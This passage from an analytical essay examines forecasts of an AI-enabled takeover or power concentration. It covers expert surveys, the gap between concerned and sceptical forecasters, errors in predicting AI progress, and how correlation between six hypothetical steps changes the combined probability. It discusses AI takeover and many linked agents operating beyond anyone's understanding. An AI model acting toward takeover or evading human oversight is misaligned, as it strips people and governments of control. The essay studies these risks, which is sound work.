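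The definitions match the claim less closely than their names suggest. The weapons category covers using AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, but does not mention who supplies them. Power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a few companies that became extremely rich might qualify without controlling any military. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, the collapse of democratic norms or $100 billion in losses. The experts in the other survey thought that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI could reach $70 billion a year by 2031 if AI progress is rapid, so a few years of losses at that level might meet the $100 billion threshold.

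One of the MIT experts described something like step 4, dependence across several states. The expert warned that if 100 or 200 linked agents were operating across the United States, Europe and Asia, nobody would know what was going on.

| Estimate | What has to happen | Closest version of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (nonplus) | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given aligned superintelligence this century | Small group |
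| 10% by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people, given rapid progress | AI takeover, among other disasters |
| 25% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Two more large democracies become authoritarian, given rapid progress | Small group, one country at a time |
| 62% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Accidents that need few of the six steps |
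| Over 10% by 2030 (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Power centralization causes a catastrophe | Small group or drift |

### Older surveys and people who disagree

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Researchers who were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI gave a median of 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability cannot be higher, and the wording must have affected at least some of the answers.

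Averages can also hide large disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The ordinary average of those two figures is 10%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.5%. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used the geometric mean to combine its members' estimates of several kinds of disaster. There are respectable arguments for both methods, but a government that read only the combined figure would not know that the choice of method had changed it more than sixfold.

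### How forecasts of AI progress have erred

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability, on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI, but had given only a 7% chance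 that it would solve such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The one clear miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and models scored 82%.

Forecasts of AI takeovers and coups may also be too low, but Todd's results are weak evidence of that. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right even though the technology advanced much faster than they expected. Underestimating a model's skill at mathematics therefore did not lead them to underestimate its effect on society, at least over this short period. Their errors about AI progress are a good reason to raise estimates for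 step 1, AI's ability to act over long periods, but a much weaker reason to raise them for step 6, which depends on how governments respond.

Political forecasts are also much slower to check. *Long range subjective probability* tests predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. The last of these could not be scored until 2022. The researchers picked these subjects because changes are rare and have known causes, which gives forecasters a fair chance. People forecasting a takeover of several countries through AI don't have that advantage, and they may also wait decades to learn from their forecasts.

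People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Wide ranges around an estimate like 23% are therefore a good sign, but may still be too narrow.

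### Multiplying the six steps

Nobody appears to have published a probability for each of the six steps. All the figures for the steps below are made up to show how the probability of the whole claim depends on the probability of each step.

If each of the six steps has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six happen is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. This is the arithmetic behind Steckler's view that takeover is improbable because an AI would have to overcome every obstacle. But the result is very sensitive to the probability of each step, and rises to 26% if each has an 80% chance.

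The steps are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the others. That is hard to believe here, since a war between great powers could make steps 2, 3 and 6 all more likely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a war, and each of these three steps is 90% likely if it happens and 10% likely if it doesn't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. All three happen in about 73% of the cases with a war and 0.1% of the cases without one, so the overall chance of all three is about 36.5%. If the steps were independent, it would be 12.5%.

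| Chance of each step | Relationship between the steps | All of three steps | All of six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 50% | Shared cause makes each 70% or 30% likely | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| 50% | Shared cause makes each 90% or 10% likely | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| 80% | Independent | 51% | 26% |

A strong shared cause makes the full claim about 17 times as likely, without changing the probability of any single step. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every step but put the overall risk at 2% and 27%, because they disagree about how strongly the steps are linked.

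Positive correlation between risks lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. If the MIT panel's 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all had the same cause and always happened together, it would be only 10%. Treating related risks as independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, whereas treating related steps as independent understates the chance that the whole sequence happens.

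Steps can also make each other less likely. If AI agents become very capable (step 1) and frighten governments by breaking into something important, they may lead those governments to inspect their weapons more carefully. A war could have this effect too, if an army lost a battle because of a supplier's software and decided to buy a second system. Suppose two steps each seem 50% likely, but the first reduces the chance of the second to 20%. The chance of both happening is then 10%, instead of the 25% it would be if they were independent.

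However strongly the steps are correlated, the whole claim can't be more likely than its least likely step. If the claim requires the same actor to gain influence over states that are enemies of each other, and the chance of that is 3%, the claim's probability is at most 3%. A sceptic with a very good argument that one step is unlikely can therefore show that the whole claim is unlikely without multiplying probabilities.

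### Whether splitting a story into steps makes it look too unlikely

Defenders of AI risk arguments often reply that almost any event looks improbable once someone splits it into enough parts. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts is valid, so the reply has to be about the values people assign to them.

The probability of each step depends on the earlier steps having happened, and a common mistake is to judge every step from today's world instead. Step 6, in which governments fail to stop a company, might seem 30% likely now because they have many ways to stop it. It could easily be 70% likely once several armies depend on a few AI systems and somebody has begun to exploit this.

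People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If six steps each have a true chance of 97%, the whole sequence has an 83% chance, but someone who cautiously writes 85% for each would get 38%. This matters little for steps that really are doubtful, as most of the six probably are, so correcting for it is not enough by itself to support the claim.

A more basic error is to treat alternatives as if all of them were required. Step 6 requires only that governments either miss the problem or be unable to fix it. If each failure independently has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one is 75%. Listing them as separate steps and multiplying their probabilities would give 25%.

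The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. This is a good objection to using the six steps to estimate the probability of extreme power concentration in general, since an autocracy could overtake its rivals without step 4. The objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim about weapons and crises, which requires all six steps by definition.

Judging the story as a whole has the opposite problem, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its event was a special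 case of the first group's. Readers of a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* could make the same mistake.

One useful method is to ask forecasters how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this between May 2022 and October 2023, using "conditional trees" of questions about AI risk. Probabilities estimated this way can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent, because each is already conditional on the earlier steps. But it is hard for forecasters to imagine, for instance, how a defence ministry would behave after all its allies had handed their targeting to one system.

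The compounding argument is weaker when one event could cause several steps than when the steps have unrelated causes. With the made-up figures above, raising every step from 50% to 60% would increase the combined probability, assuming independence, only from 1.6% to 4.7%. It would be more useful to find out whether a war would make armies buy from fewer suppliers, inspect less and trust AI advice more at the same time than to refine these figures.
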